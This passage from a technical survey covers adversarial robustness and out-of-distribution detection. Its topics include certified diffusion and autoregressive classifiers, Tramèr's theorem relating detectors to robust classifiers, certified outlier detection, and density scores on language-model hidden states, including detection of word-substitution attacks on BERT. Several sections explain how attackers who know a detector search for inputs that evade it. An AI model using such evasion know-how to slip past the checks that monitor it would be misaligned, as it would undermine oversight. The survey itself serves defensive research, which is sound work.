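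A proof avoids the question of whether the attack was strong enough. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, showed that averaging over noise limits how fast the diffusion classifier's output can change. That alone guaranteed an average $L_2$ radius of only 0.156. For larger guarantees they used randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a vote. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the winning class gets at least a share $p_A$ of the votes and no other class gets more than $p_B$, then no change shorter than

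$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the result. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the radius is 0.58.

Because each vote is on a noisy picture, Chen and colleagues derived a version of the diffusion classifier for noisy inputs. It classified 91.2% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. It classified 70.7% correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least 0.5, and 38.2% with a radius of at least 1.0. An $L_\infty$ attack of size 8/255 can have an $L_2$ length of 1.74, so these guarantees do not cover the attacks in the middle column of the table above. Of the ImageNet pictures, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, 38.3% had a guaranteed radius of at least 0.5.

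An ordinary classifier needs one network evaluation per image, while this method needs many millions. Chen and colleagues put the number at $10^9$ for a CIFAR-10 image, although the quantities they multiply (10,000 noisy copies, 1,000 noise levels and ten classes) give $10^8$.

### Autoregressive classifiers and the cost per picture

Autoregressive models need less computation because they compute a likelihood in a single pass per class. In *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025) used a model that turns a picture into 680 discrete tokens, ordered from coarse to fine, and predicts each level of detail from the coarser ones. The coarse levels contain few tokens, so the classifier uses them to shortlist ten classes before it computes full likelihoods. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to raise a picture's likelihood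 under the correct label and lower it under wrong ones, which addresses the weakness Fetaya and colleagues had found in maximum-likelihood training.

They compared accuracy and computing cost on 100 ImageNet classes:

| Classifier | Accuracy (%) | Billions of operations per picture |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.9 | 4.1 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 94.2 | 16.9 |
| Diffusion classifier | 90.3 | 415,056 |
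| Autoregressive, basic version | 83.3 | 14,105 |
| Autoregressive, improved version | 89.3 | 4,649 |

The improved version uses 89 times less compute than the diffusion classifier but still over 1,000 times more than a more accurate ResNet-50. Without a shortlist, the compute needed by any such classifier grows in proportion to the number of classes.

However, the autoregressive classifier was less robust to changes of style than the diffusion classifier. On sketches of the same kinds of object, it classified 34.0% correctly, compared with 53.7% for the diffusion classifier and 45.5% for ResNet-50. Chen, Inouye and Gao infer that the diffusion classifier's advantage comes from learning to remove noise rather than from being generative. This inference fits the contrast between the diffusion and score-based classifiers on CIFAR-10.

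Their main experiments do not include adversarial perturbations, but one observation suggests the method may be vulnerable to them. Adding slight noise to a picture's features left the reconstructed picture looking almost the same, but changed 69% of its tokens and noticeably changed its likelihood. Averaging the likelihood over several noisy versions improved accuracy, but an attacker could search for the perturbations that change the tokens most.

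## Detection when the attacker knows the detector

Testing a detector on pictures of house numbers measures its average detection rate. Nobody chose the pictures based on the detector's scores, so a detector that catches 95% of them will probably catch about 95% of the next batch. But an attacker who knows the detector chooses an input to evade it, and needs to find only one small change that succeeds.

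An attacker can search directly for changes that fool both the classifier and the detector, so their rarity offers little protection. If one in a billion permitted changes fools both, a test with a million random changes has only about a 0.1% chance of including one.

A density score has no special protection against an attacker who knows the detector. Fetaya and colleagues proved that even when a density model fits the data almost perfectly, an attacker can still have ways to alter more than a third of inputs without being detected. Many published detectors failed once researchers tested them against attackers of this kind.

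A high detection rate in a new paper may come from a good detector or a weak attack, and you can't tell which from the rate alone. Tramèr found a way to check such rates without running an attack, in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022).

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

In Tramèr's theorem, a detector is a classifier that may also reject inputs. It is robust on a picture $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it classifies $x$ correctly and either correctly classifies or rejects every picture within $\epsilon$ of $x$. The first condition rules out a detector that rejects everything. A classifier that cannot reject is robust only if it correctly classifies every picture within $\epsilon$ of $x$.

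The theorem states that a detector that is robust at distance $\epsilon$ on, say, 90% of pictures can be turned into a classifier that is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$ on at least 90% of them. The classifier is also at least as accurate as the detector on unaltered pictures. Given a possibly altered picture $\hat{x}$, it does the following:

1. It runs the detector on $\hat{x}$ and returns the detector's class if there is one.
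2. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, it searches for any picture $x'$ within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ that the detector accepts, and returns the class of $x'$.
3. If there is no such picture, it guesses.

To see why this works, take a picture $x$ on which the detector is robust at distance $\epsilon$, and let an attacker move it by at most $\epsilon/2$ to $\hat{x}$. If the detector returns a class for $\hat{x}$, the class is correct, because $\hat{x}$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the search in step 2 cannot come up empty, because $x$ is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts $x$. The search may find a different picture $x'$ first, but the triangle inequality gives

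$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

So $x'$ is also within $\epsilon$ of $x$, and since the detector accepts it, its class must be correct.

For example, trucks lie at 0 on a line and ships at 10. The detector labels points below 1 "truck" and points above 9 "ship", and rejects everything in between, so it is robust at distance 8. If an attacker moves a truck to 4, the detector rejects it, and the classifier searches between 0 and 8. The only accepted points in that range are labeled "truck", so the classifier is correct. If the attacker moves the truck to 6 instead, the search runs from 2 to 10, where the only accepted points are labeled "ship", and the classifier gets the truck wrong.

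The same relation holds for error-correcting codes. Suppose a transmitter sends each bit three times, so the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because it takes three to turn one valid message into the other. But it can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message, so 010 becomes 000. In Tramèr's analogy, natural pictures are the valid messages and the perturbation is the transmission error.

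Conversely, a classifier that is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$ gives a detector that is robust at distance $\epsilon$. The detector rejects any input within $\epsilon/2$ of a picture that the classifier labels differently. Suppose an attacker moves $x$ by at most $\epsilon$ to a point that the classifier gets wrong. The midpoint is within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$, so the classifier labels it correctly. It is also within $\epsilon/2$ of the altered picture, so the labels disagree and the detector rejects the altered picture. This argument needs a midpoint, which always exists for the $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ distances. In the one-dimensional case, a classifier that switches from "truck" to "ship" at 5 gives exactly the detector described above.

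This direction has a drawback that the other does not, because the new detector also rejects unaltered pictures close to a class boundary. Tramèr can therefore guarantee the detector's ordinary accuracy only up to the classifier's robust accuracy.

### What published detectors implied

Suppose a paper reports a CIFAR-10 detector with 90% robust accuracy when no pixel value may change by more than 8/255. Many readers might find this plausible, because people generally think detection is easier than classification. By the theorem, however, the detector yields a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best figure known to Tramèr at that distance was about 79%, from a classifier published in 2021 and trained without extra data, so a claim to have a classifier with 90% would have immediately raised suspicion. Robust classifiers have improved since then, so checking a new detector this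 way requires a current figure.

Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors. Most of the papers do not report robust accuracy as the theorem defines it, so he estimated it by subtracting three error rates from 100%: the share of normal inputs rejected, the share of adversarial inputs missed, and the classifier's ordinary error. This counts some failures twice, so the estimate is lower than the robust accuracy that the papers' results imply. For one CIFAR-10 detector, the rates were 20%, 19% and 5%, which gives an estimated robust accuracy of 56%, while the best classifier at half the distance reached 10%.

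Twelve of the 14 implied a classifier well beyond the best one known, or at least somewhat beyond it. They include four methods from earlier sections:

| Detector | Data and size of change | Implied robust accuracy (%) | Best classifier at half the size (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density with dropout | CIFAR-10, $L_2$ of 2.7 | 43 | 36 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST, $L_2$ of 4.2 | 99 | 72 |
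| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ of 20/255 | 81 | 59 |
| Generative classifiers | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ of 26/255 | 80 | 44 |

None of the papers claimed a breakthrough in classification. Tramèr compares this to one of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's warning signs of a mistaken mathematical proof, which is that the method would also prove a much stronger result that the paper never mentions.

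The audit treats detection rates on a few fixed attacks as claims about every possible attack. Some of the original papers made no such claim, so the table does not refute them. Kernel density may well detect the attacks it was tested on. The table does show that anyone who takes those results as evidence of general robustness must also believe there has been a large advance in classification.

Some results come with a proof of robustness, so they need no such inference. These certified results for classification and detection match the theorem closely. In Tramèr's comparison, the best certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at a distance of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. At 8/255 and 16/255 respectively, the figures were 33% and 32%.

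### What the theorem leaves open

The biggest gap is the computation that step 2 of the construction requires. This step searches a region with thousands of dimensions for an accepted picture, and nobody knows how to do this reliably for a neural network in a reasonable time. A good detector might therefore exist even if no practical classifier is as robust.

Tramèr argues that this loophole is probably small. The construction uses the finished detector unchanged and needs no further training data, and the evidence he cites suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by data than by computing power. For example, adversarial training reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images and fails only on new ones. For a simple task with Gaussian classes, there is also a proof that robustness requires more data no matter how much computation one uses.

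That argument dates from 2022, when Tramèr knew of no way to gain robustness by using more computation. The diffusion classifiers of Chen and colleagues, which require a lot of computation, may be an exception, but this is uncertain because their figures depend on an approximate attack.

The theorem also assumes an attacker who can find any input within the distance. It doesn't apply to a detector that only has to stop people who don't know it exists, or who can try just a few inputs. Such a detector could be useful without implying anything about classification. The theorem further requires that the size of a change be measured by a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. This excludes the usual measure for a sticker placed on an object, which is the number of adjoining pixels it covers.

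Within its scope, though, the theorem extends known limits on classifiers to detectors. If a task forces a trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy for classifiers at some distance, the same trade-off applies to detectors at twice that distance.

One response is to train the detector against informed attackers. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, leave the classifier unchanged and train a separate detector on pictures altered to fool both. They report much better detection of such pictures on CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet. They also report no loss of accuracy on clean pictures, which is guaranteed for the classifier because they never retrain it. The detector could still raise false alarms, which Tramèr's definition counts as errors. Strong results from this kind of training need the same comparison with robust classifiers as any other strong detection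 results.

### Unfamiliar inputs altered to look normal

The theorem applies to pictures that have a correct class. A picture of a house number belongs to none of the network's ten classes, so a detector that robustly rejects it does not automatically yield a robust classifier. This makes guarantees easier to obtain.

The attacker now starts with a house number and changes it slightly so that the detector accepts it. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) defend only against this attack, and not against changes to familiar pictures such as trucks, for two reasons. An imperceptible change should never make the detector accept a house number, but the right response to an altered truck is less clear. The detector should accept the truck if the change looks like camera noise, but could reasonably reject it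 if the change is highly unusual. Defending familiar pictures also tends to reduce accuracy, which they wanted to avoid.

### Two Gaussian mixtures and a classifier

Earlier work had already proved something about inputs far from the data, using density models. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, fitted one density $p(x \mid \text{in})$ to the training pictures and another, $p(x \mid \text{out})$, to 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge collection that stands in for all other pictures. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs are equally common, and an unfamiliar input says nothing about the $K$ classes, Bayes' rule gives

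$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{in})\,p_{\text{net}}(y \mid x) + \frac{1}{K}\,p(x \mid \text{out})}{p(x \mid \text{in}) + p(x \mid \text{out})}$$

where $p_{\text{net}}$ is the softmax output of an ordinary network. The two densities only adjust the confidence. They never change which class comes first, so they cannot directly cause a classification error.

Both densities are mixtures of 100 Gaussians over the pixels. Flows and autoencoders fit pictures far better, but nobody can control their likelihood away from the data, and they suffer from the likelihood paradox. With Gaussians, every component of the out-density only needs to be wider than every component of the in-density. The in-density then decays faster away from the data, so the ratio $p(x \mid \text{in})/p(x \mid \text{out})$ tends to 0 and the confidence tends to $1/K$, whatever the network's output.

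For instance, suppose the in-distribution and out-distribution densities are one-dimensional Gaussians with the same centre and standard deviations of 1 and 2 respectively. With ten classes and a network that is always 100% confident, the combined confidence is 70% at the centre, 38% at a distance of 2, 16% at a distance of 3 and 10.02% at a distance of 5. Meinke and Hein give a formula for the distance at which the confidence is guaranteed to be within any chosen margin of $1/K$. This guarantee fixes the defect that Hein and colleagues had proved for ordinary ReLU networks, whose confidence tends to 1 as the distance grows.

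They also bounded the confidence over a whole ball of radius $R$ around a picture $x_0$. The bound assumes the worst on every count at once. It computes the in-density as if the attacker had moved a distance $R$ straight towards every one of its centres, and the out-density as if the attacker had moved $R$ straight away from every one of its centres. Let $u_k$ be the distance from $x_0$ to centre $k$ of the in-density, and $v_j$ the distance to centre $j$ of the out-density. The largest possible ratio of the two densities is then at most

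$$b(R) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, e^{-r_k^2/2s_k^2}}{\sum_j w'_j\, e^{-q_j^2/2t_j^2}}, \qquad r_k = \max(u_k - R,\, 0), \qquad q_j = v_j + R$$

where $w_k$ and $w'_j$ are the components' weights, and $s_k$ and $t_j$ their widths. No class can get a probability above

$$\frac{1 + K\,b(R)}{K\,(1 + b(R))}$$

anywhere in the ball. Since $b$ grows with $R$, one can fix a limit on the confidence and find the largest radius that respects it by repeatedly halving an interval. Meinke and Hein chose a limit of 1.1 times the uniform value, which is 11% for ten classes and requires $b(R)$ to be at most 0.011.

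They tested this on 200 pictures of random noise. A search then looked inside each certified ball for the input with the most normal score under each detector. These are the AUROCs for networks trained on CIFAR-10, in percent:

| Detector | Plain noise | Worst input in the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 96.8 | 0.0 |
| ODIN | 98.8 | 0.0 |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 100.0 | 0.0 |
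| Outlier Exposure | 98.8 | 0.0 |
| Training on altered outliers (ACET) | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Gaussian mixtures | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The Mahalanobis score goes from perfect to entirely wrong. However, these balls are much larger than the usual imperceptible perturbations, and some of the pictures found in them look quite different from the original noise. Meinke and Hein checked that none of the balls contained a training or test picture, so there was no good reason for a detector to accept the pictures found there.

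The guarantee barely reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10, where it was 94.2% compared with 94.4% for the ordinary network. On CIFAR-100 it was 74.1% compared with 76.7%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary that the method loses no accuracy. Without an attack, detection was nearly as good as with Outlier Exposure (98.2% against 98.8% for house numbers). The combined model gave 5.3% of genuine CIFAR-10 test photographs a confidence below 11%, so the provable AUROC for the noise test is 94.7%, not 100%.

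The main weakness is that the balls surround noise. The bound is of little use around a photograph of an unfamiliar object, because a mixture of 100 Gaussians cannot distinguish a kangaroo from a deer. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) also found the bound useless under the common rule that limits the change to each pixel value. The certified region is an ellipsoid whose shape follows the covariance of the training pictures, so it is extremely thin in directions where those pictures hardly vary. The ellipsoid has to be enormous to contain even a small cube of pixel changes, and a bound that covers so much space permits high confidence. Even around noise, the bound exceeded the highest confidence on any real test picture.

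### Certified bounds around each outlier

Bitterwolf and colleagues dropped the density models and bounded the network's own confidence. They used interval bound propagation, which passes a range of values through the network instead of a single value. Suppose two pixels have the values 0.5 and 0.3, each may change by up to 0.1, and a unit computes twice the first minus the second. The unit's output then lies between 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0. The next layer receives this range, and so on up to the class scores. The largest possible difference between each pair of class scores is then used to compute an upper limit on the confidence.

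The limit is always valid but can be loose, because each layer treats its inputs as if they varied independently. If two units both copy the first pixel and a third subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0, but the computed range runs from −0.2 to 0.2. These errors grow with depth, so the method works only for fairly shallow networks trained to keep the ranges narrow. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore added the limit to the training loss so that training would lower it for pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images.

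Some of those pictures show airplanes, cats or trucks. Forcing low confidence around them also lowers it for real CIFAR-10 photographs, so one version of the method applies the limit only to the 80% of outliers for which it is easiest to achieve. The permitted change was 0.3 for MNIST, 0.03 for SVHN and 0.01 for CIFAR-10, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, the results in percent were as follows:

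| Training | Accuracy | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, after a search | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1 | 84.3 | 13.0 | 0 |
| Outlier Exposure | 90.7 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 0 |
| Gaussian mixtures | 91.6 | 93.0 | 23.3 | 0 |
| ACET | 89.3 | 90.7 | 74.5 | 0 |
| Certified, easiest 80% | 90.1 | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| Certified, all outliers | 90.1 | 70.0 | 54.7 | 54.2 |

The last column compares each normal photograph with the highest confidence that any permitted change to an outlier could produce. A guaranteed 42.3% is therefore much better than it looks next to the usual 50% for guessing, which assumes unaltered outliers, but the detector is still far from dependable. On unaltered pictures, certifying all outliers scores more than 20 points lower than Outlier Exposure.

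The method did far better when the known data was easy to tell apart from everything else. A network trained on house numbers had an AUROC of 99.7% on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs and a guaranteed 98.1% on altered ones, with no loss of accuracy. A network trained on handwritten digits had an AUROC of 99.0% on unaltered letters, which were not in its training data, but a guaranteed AUROC of only 3.3% on altered letters. The permitted change of 0.3 is large for such pictures, and a few strokes can separate a letter from a digit.

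Accuracy looks unharmed in the table because every row uses a similar shallow network. Commonly used deeper networks reach about 95% on CIFAR-10.

### A small certified network beside a large ordinary one

Meinke and colleagues removed that handicap by going back to the formula with two densities. The formula needs only their ratio, and a network that learns to separate familiar from unfamiliar pictures estimates the ratio directly. They call its output $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ and combine it with an ordinary classifier:

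$$p(y \mid x) = p_{\text{net}}(y \mid x)\,p(\text{in} \mid x) + \frac{1}{K}\left(1 - p(\text{in} \mid x)\right)$$

No class probability can exceed 1, so a limit on $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ also limits the confidence. If interval bounds guarantee that $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ stays below 0.2 around an image of a house number, the confidence for ten classes stays below 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 28%, however badly the attacker misleads the classifier. Only the small five-layer network needs a certificate, so the classifier can have any depth. A classifier trained with Outlier Exposure already has low confidence on unaltered outliers, so the small network matters mainly under attack.

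They also forced the weights in the small network's last layer to be negative. The network's hidden activations cannot be negative and normally grow as an input moves away from the data, so its output falls without limit. As a result, $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ tends to 0 and the confidence again tends to $1/K$.

With a permitted change of 0.01, the results in percent include these:

| Known data | Accuracy (ordinary network) | Unfamiliar data | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, guaranteed |
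|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.0 (95.0) | House numbers | 98.3 | 53.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.0 (95.0) | CIFAR-100 | 89.8 | 46.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.2 (77.4) | House numbers | 91.5 | 19.7 |
| Animals from ImageNet | 97.3 (96.3) | Flowers | 96.9 | 57.5 |
| Animals from ImageNet | 97.3 (96.3) | Cars | 99.9 | 65.7 |

Accuracy is nearly the same as the ordinary network's, and detection of unaltered images is within about a point of Outlier Exposure. The strongest attack tested lowered the AUROC to within 1.4 points of the guaranteed minimum in every case, so a stronger attack could lower it by at most another 1.4 points.

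The much weaker guarantee on CIFAR-100 comes partly from an assumption about how common outliers are. The small network is trained on equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar pictures, which makes its estimates of $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ very conservative. To restore good detection on unaltered pictures, Meinke and colleagues added a constant to its output. This is equivalent to assuming that familiar pictures are about 20 times as common as unfamiliar ones for CIFAR-10, and about 150 times for CIFAR-100. A larger constant raises $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ everywhere, which weakens the guarantee. Smyth's threshold for the antenna monitor also depended on a guess about how common outliers are.

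The most serious practical limitation is the threshold. A guaranteed AUROC of 53.3% means that in about half of the comparisons between a familiar photograph and an outlier, the familiar photograph is guaranteed to get the higher confidence. Most of these comparisons involve photographs the classifier is very sure about. To accept 95% of familiar photographs, a detector needs a lower threshold, and nearly all the proven upper limits on the outliers' confidence are above it. At that threshold, none of the methods Meinke and colleagues tested, including this one, could guarantee a useful detection rate.

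### Training and smoothing without a guarantee

In the tables above, training on altered outliers gives better results under attack than certified training does, but those results depend on how well the attack searches for damaging changes. Meinke and colleagues re-examined ACET and ATOM, two methods that train on altered outliers, using published networks with nearly perfect reported results for changes of up to 8/255. With better searches, three of the four networks had almost no robustness left to changes of only 0.01, about a third as large.

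Retraining the networks did not help much. On CIFAR-10 with altered house numbers, ATOM had an AUROC of 24.1% and ACET had 4.6%, both below the 53.3% that the certified method guarantees. Yet Bitterwolf and colleagues had measured 88.0% for ACET on the same pair with a shallower network. This kind of training seems to succeed on some runs and fail on others. It succeeded for ATOM on CIFAR-100, where the AUROC on altered house numbers was 67.0%, but accuracy fell from 77.4% to 68.3%.

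Recent work on such training includes *RODEO* (2025), which exposes the detector to outliers adapted to the task, and *HALO* (2025), which uses joint optimisation. Other methods try to get robustness from a network that is already trained. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) observes that small changes affect the score of a familiar picture less than that of an unfamiliar one. Its method, PRO, therefore replaces a picture's score with the lowest score in its neighbourhood. The paper recommends using an adversarially trained network.

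Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, use random changes instead. Their method, ROSS, adds noise to 25 copies of a picture and computes an ordinary detection score for each. It takes the median $m$ of the 25 scores and their typical deviation from it, $s$, and combines them:

$$S(x) = \min(m, c) + \max(0,\, m - c)\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{s}\right)$$

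The constant $c$ is the level that 95% of familiar pictures exceed. A picture above $c$ gets a bonus for stable scores. With $c = 2$, $m = 3$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, the result is 4 if $s$ is 0.05 but only 3.1 if $s$ is 0.5. Pictures below $c$ get no bonus, because some very unfamiliar pictures have stable, low scores.

In tests on CIFAR-10 with six unfamiliar datasets, changes of up to 8/255 to the unfamiliar pictures reduced the average AUROC of softmax confidence to 3.8%, and that of a score based on distance to the class boundaries to 17.9%. PRO raised the latter to only 19.6%, while ROSS raised it to 58.8%. However, Stoica and colleagues ran PRO on ordinary networks, not the adversarially trained ones that its paper recommends.

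The amount of noise sets the balance between ordinary and robust detection. These are AUROCs in percent for ROSS with another base score, which measures how spread out the class probabilities are:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Unaltered | Changes up to 4/255 | Changes up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2 | 55.7 | 18.9 |
| 0.05 | 89.6 | 66.7 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 84.7 | 71.6 | 54.3 |
| 0.25 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 50.5 |

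Most of the benefit may come from the median alone. On unaltered images, the stability bonus raised AUROC by one point on CIFAR-10, by 0.03 points on ImageNet and not at all on CIFAR-100.

The attacker in these tables knew the base score but did not target ROSS. Stoica and colleagues argue that targeting the base score is the stronger attack when there is so little noise. In their one test where the attacker targeted ROSS itself, with changes of up to 4/255 and five noisy copies, the AUROC was about 3 points higher than in the standard test. That is encouraging, but ATOM and ACET also had good results until someone searched harder for adversarial inputs, and ROSS has no proven bound.

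## Density scores on the hidden states of language models

An attacker can change every pixel of a photograph invisibly, but in text has to swap one word for another, which a reader can see. The density model's input is also different for text. A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer computes a feature vector, called a hidden state, for each token. A prompt of 200 tokens therefore has 200 vectors per layer, and most detectors reduce them to one by averaging them or keeping only the last. Models that write text often have no fixed classes, so there may be no class means to measure distances from. Hidden states commonly have between 768 and 4,096 features, while a developer may have only a few dozen examples of normal prompts.

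### Estimating a covariance from too few examples

With fewer examples than features, a covariance matrix has no inverse, which was also the problem with fitting a separate Gaussian to each CIFAR-100 class. Suppose a detector uses two features and has only two calibration prompts, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Their mean is (0, 0) and their covariance matrix is

$$\hat\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

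Both prompts lie on one diagonal line, so the variance is 2 along the line and 0 across it. The determinant is 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0, so the matrix has no inverse. A new prompt at (1, −1) deviates only across the line, and its squared distance would be 2/0. In general, $N$ examples vary around their mean in at most $N-1$ directions, so 50 prompts with 768 features leave at least 719 directions with no variance.

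Covariance shrinkage mixes the estimate with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

$$\hat\Sigma_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\hat\Sigma + \lambda\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}{d}\,I$$

Here $d$ is the number of features and $\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma)$ is the sum of their variances. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the variances in the example become 1.8 along the line and 0.2 across it. The prompt at (1, −1) then has a squared distance of 2/0.2 = 10, compared with 2/1.8 = 1.1 for a prompt at (1, 1). These distances depend strongly on $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.01$ the first squared distance would be 200, and with $\lambda = 1$ both would be 2, because the score would not depend on the shape of the data. The widely used Ledoit–Wolf method estimates a suitable $\lambda$ from the calibration data.

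The ordinary Mahalanobis score performs poorly when a system has only a few examples, such as five, of each kind of user request. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) proposes shrinkage for such systems.

### Out-of-domain requests and documents

With plenty of data, the ordinary Mahalanobis score works well on text. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) tested it on requests to digital assistants. The language model RoBERTa was fine-tuned on the CLINC collection's 150 intents, such as asking for the weather. On requests outside those intents, the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 98.4%, compared with 97.1% for softmax confidence. Its detection rate at 95% acceptance was 92.7%, compared with 87.5% for softmax confidence.

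Fine-tuning seems to make the features suitable for density scores. Afterwards, the 150 class means had nearly equal lengths and were almost perpendicular, and most requests lay close to their own class mean. Familiar requests therefore varied mainly in about 150 directions, while unfamiliar ones also deviated in the others. Without fine-tuning, the two groups were almost indistinguishable in those other directions. As in Kamoi and Kobayashi's image networks, a single Gaussian for all the data did about as well as one per class, and it worked better with small training sets.

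Some of the worst errors came from wrong labels in the test data. Others involved requests close to a known intent. For instance, the detector accepted a request to read a text message because sending one was a known intent.

A summarisation model has no intents or other classes. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, therefore fitted one Gaussian to the averaged hidden states of the training articles and another to those of their reference summaries. For the relative Mahalanobis distance, they also fitted a Gaussian for general text to a broad collection of web pages. The table shows AUROCs in percent for a model trained on BBC news. Perplexity, the usual alternative, is high when the model assigns low probability to the words of its own summary.

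| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | Other newspapers | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | 42.4 | 66.5 | 90.9 | 85.1 |
| Article, Mahalanobis | 65.1 | 79.9 | 97.4 | 99.5 |
| Article, relative | 82.8 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Summary, Mahalanobis | 94.4 | 93.3 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| Summary, relative | 95.8 | 96.2 | 99.8 | 99.8 |

On CNN and Daily Mail articles, perplexity did worse than guessing. A common faulty summary of CNN articles was "All images are copyrighted", and a model can assign high probability to a stock phrase like this. Ren and colleagues suggest that the summary's distance works well because faulty summaries look so different from good ones.

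A logistic regression trained to separate BBC articles from web pages did even better on CNN and Daily Mail articles, with an AUROC of 99.7%. But it gave other news and chat dialogues similar scores, whereas the relative distance placed other news between BBC articles and chat dialogues. The relative distance is therefore useful for a system that should still summarise other newspapers but refuse chat logs. It failed on legal texts in a translation test, where its AUROC on the input was 38.9%. Those texts shared more of their individual words with the training data than any other test set.

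Averaging the hidden states can also hide what is unusual about a text. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two tokens per text. In familiar texts, one token lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In unfamiliar texts, the tokens lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

The method replaces the plain average of the token vectors with a weighted one. For a learned direction $w$, each token vector $z_s$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{\beta\, w^\top z_s}$, so vectors that point along $w$ count for more. It does this for many directions and adds up the squared deviations from the training data. If $\beta = 0$, all tokens count equally, and if there are also as many directions as features, the score reduces to the Mahalanobis distance.

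Hofmann and colleagues repeated the BBC experiment using the article's distance. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the detection rate at 95% acceptance was 7.8% with the Mahalanobis score and 87.1% with the weighted version. Averaged over four unfamiliar sets, weighting raised the rate from 60.3% to 95.3%. The gain was much smaller in translation, where the rate rose from 22.9% with the best earlier method to 29.6%.

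Even a reliable distance score does not show that an answer is wrong. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) applies several of these scores to the hidden states of generated answers and recommends reading them as signs of familiarity rather than of confidence in the answer.

### Word substitutions that fool text classifiers

In a word-substitution attack, someone replaces words with near-synonyms until a classifier makes an error, such as labelling a hostile film review favourable. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) presents a density detector that needs no examples of such attacks. It fits one Gaussian per class to the last-layer features of the classifier, a fine-tuned BERT or RoBERTa.

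The raw covariance matrices turned out to be almost singular, with smallest variances of about $10^{-12}$. In a direction like that, a deviation of one millionth adds 1 to the squared distance, so tiny numerical errors can affect the score. Yoo and colleagues dealt with this in two steps instead of using shrinkage:

1. Kernel principal component analysis, which can follow curved patterns in the data, reduces the 768 features to 100.
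2. The minimum covariance determinant method looks for the most compact subset of the training texts, here just over half of them, and estimates the mean and covariance from that subset alone. Atypical training texts then no longer shift the mean or widen the Gaussian.

They tested four attacks on film reviews, restaurant reviews and news headlines. The detector had the highest AUROC in 29 of 30 combinations of attack, dataset and model. These are AUROCs in percent for BERT against TextFooler, a standard attack:

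| Detector | Long film reviews (IMDB) | News headlines (AG-News) | Short film reviews (SST-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity under GPT-2 | 76.9 | 91.0 | 73.1 |
| Rare words | 87.1 | 84.2 | 73.6 |
| Ordinary Gaussian | 94.5 | 93.5 | 79.8 |
| With kernel PCA | 96.8 | 97.1 | 86.3 |
| With both steps | 97.7 | 96.9 | 87.7 |

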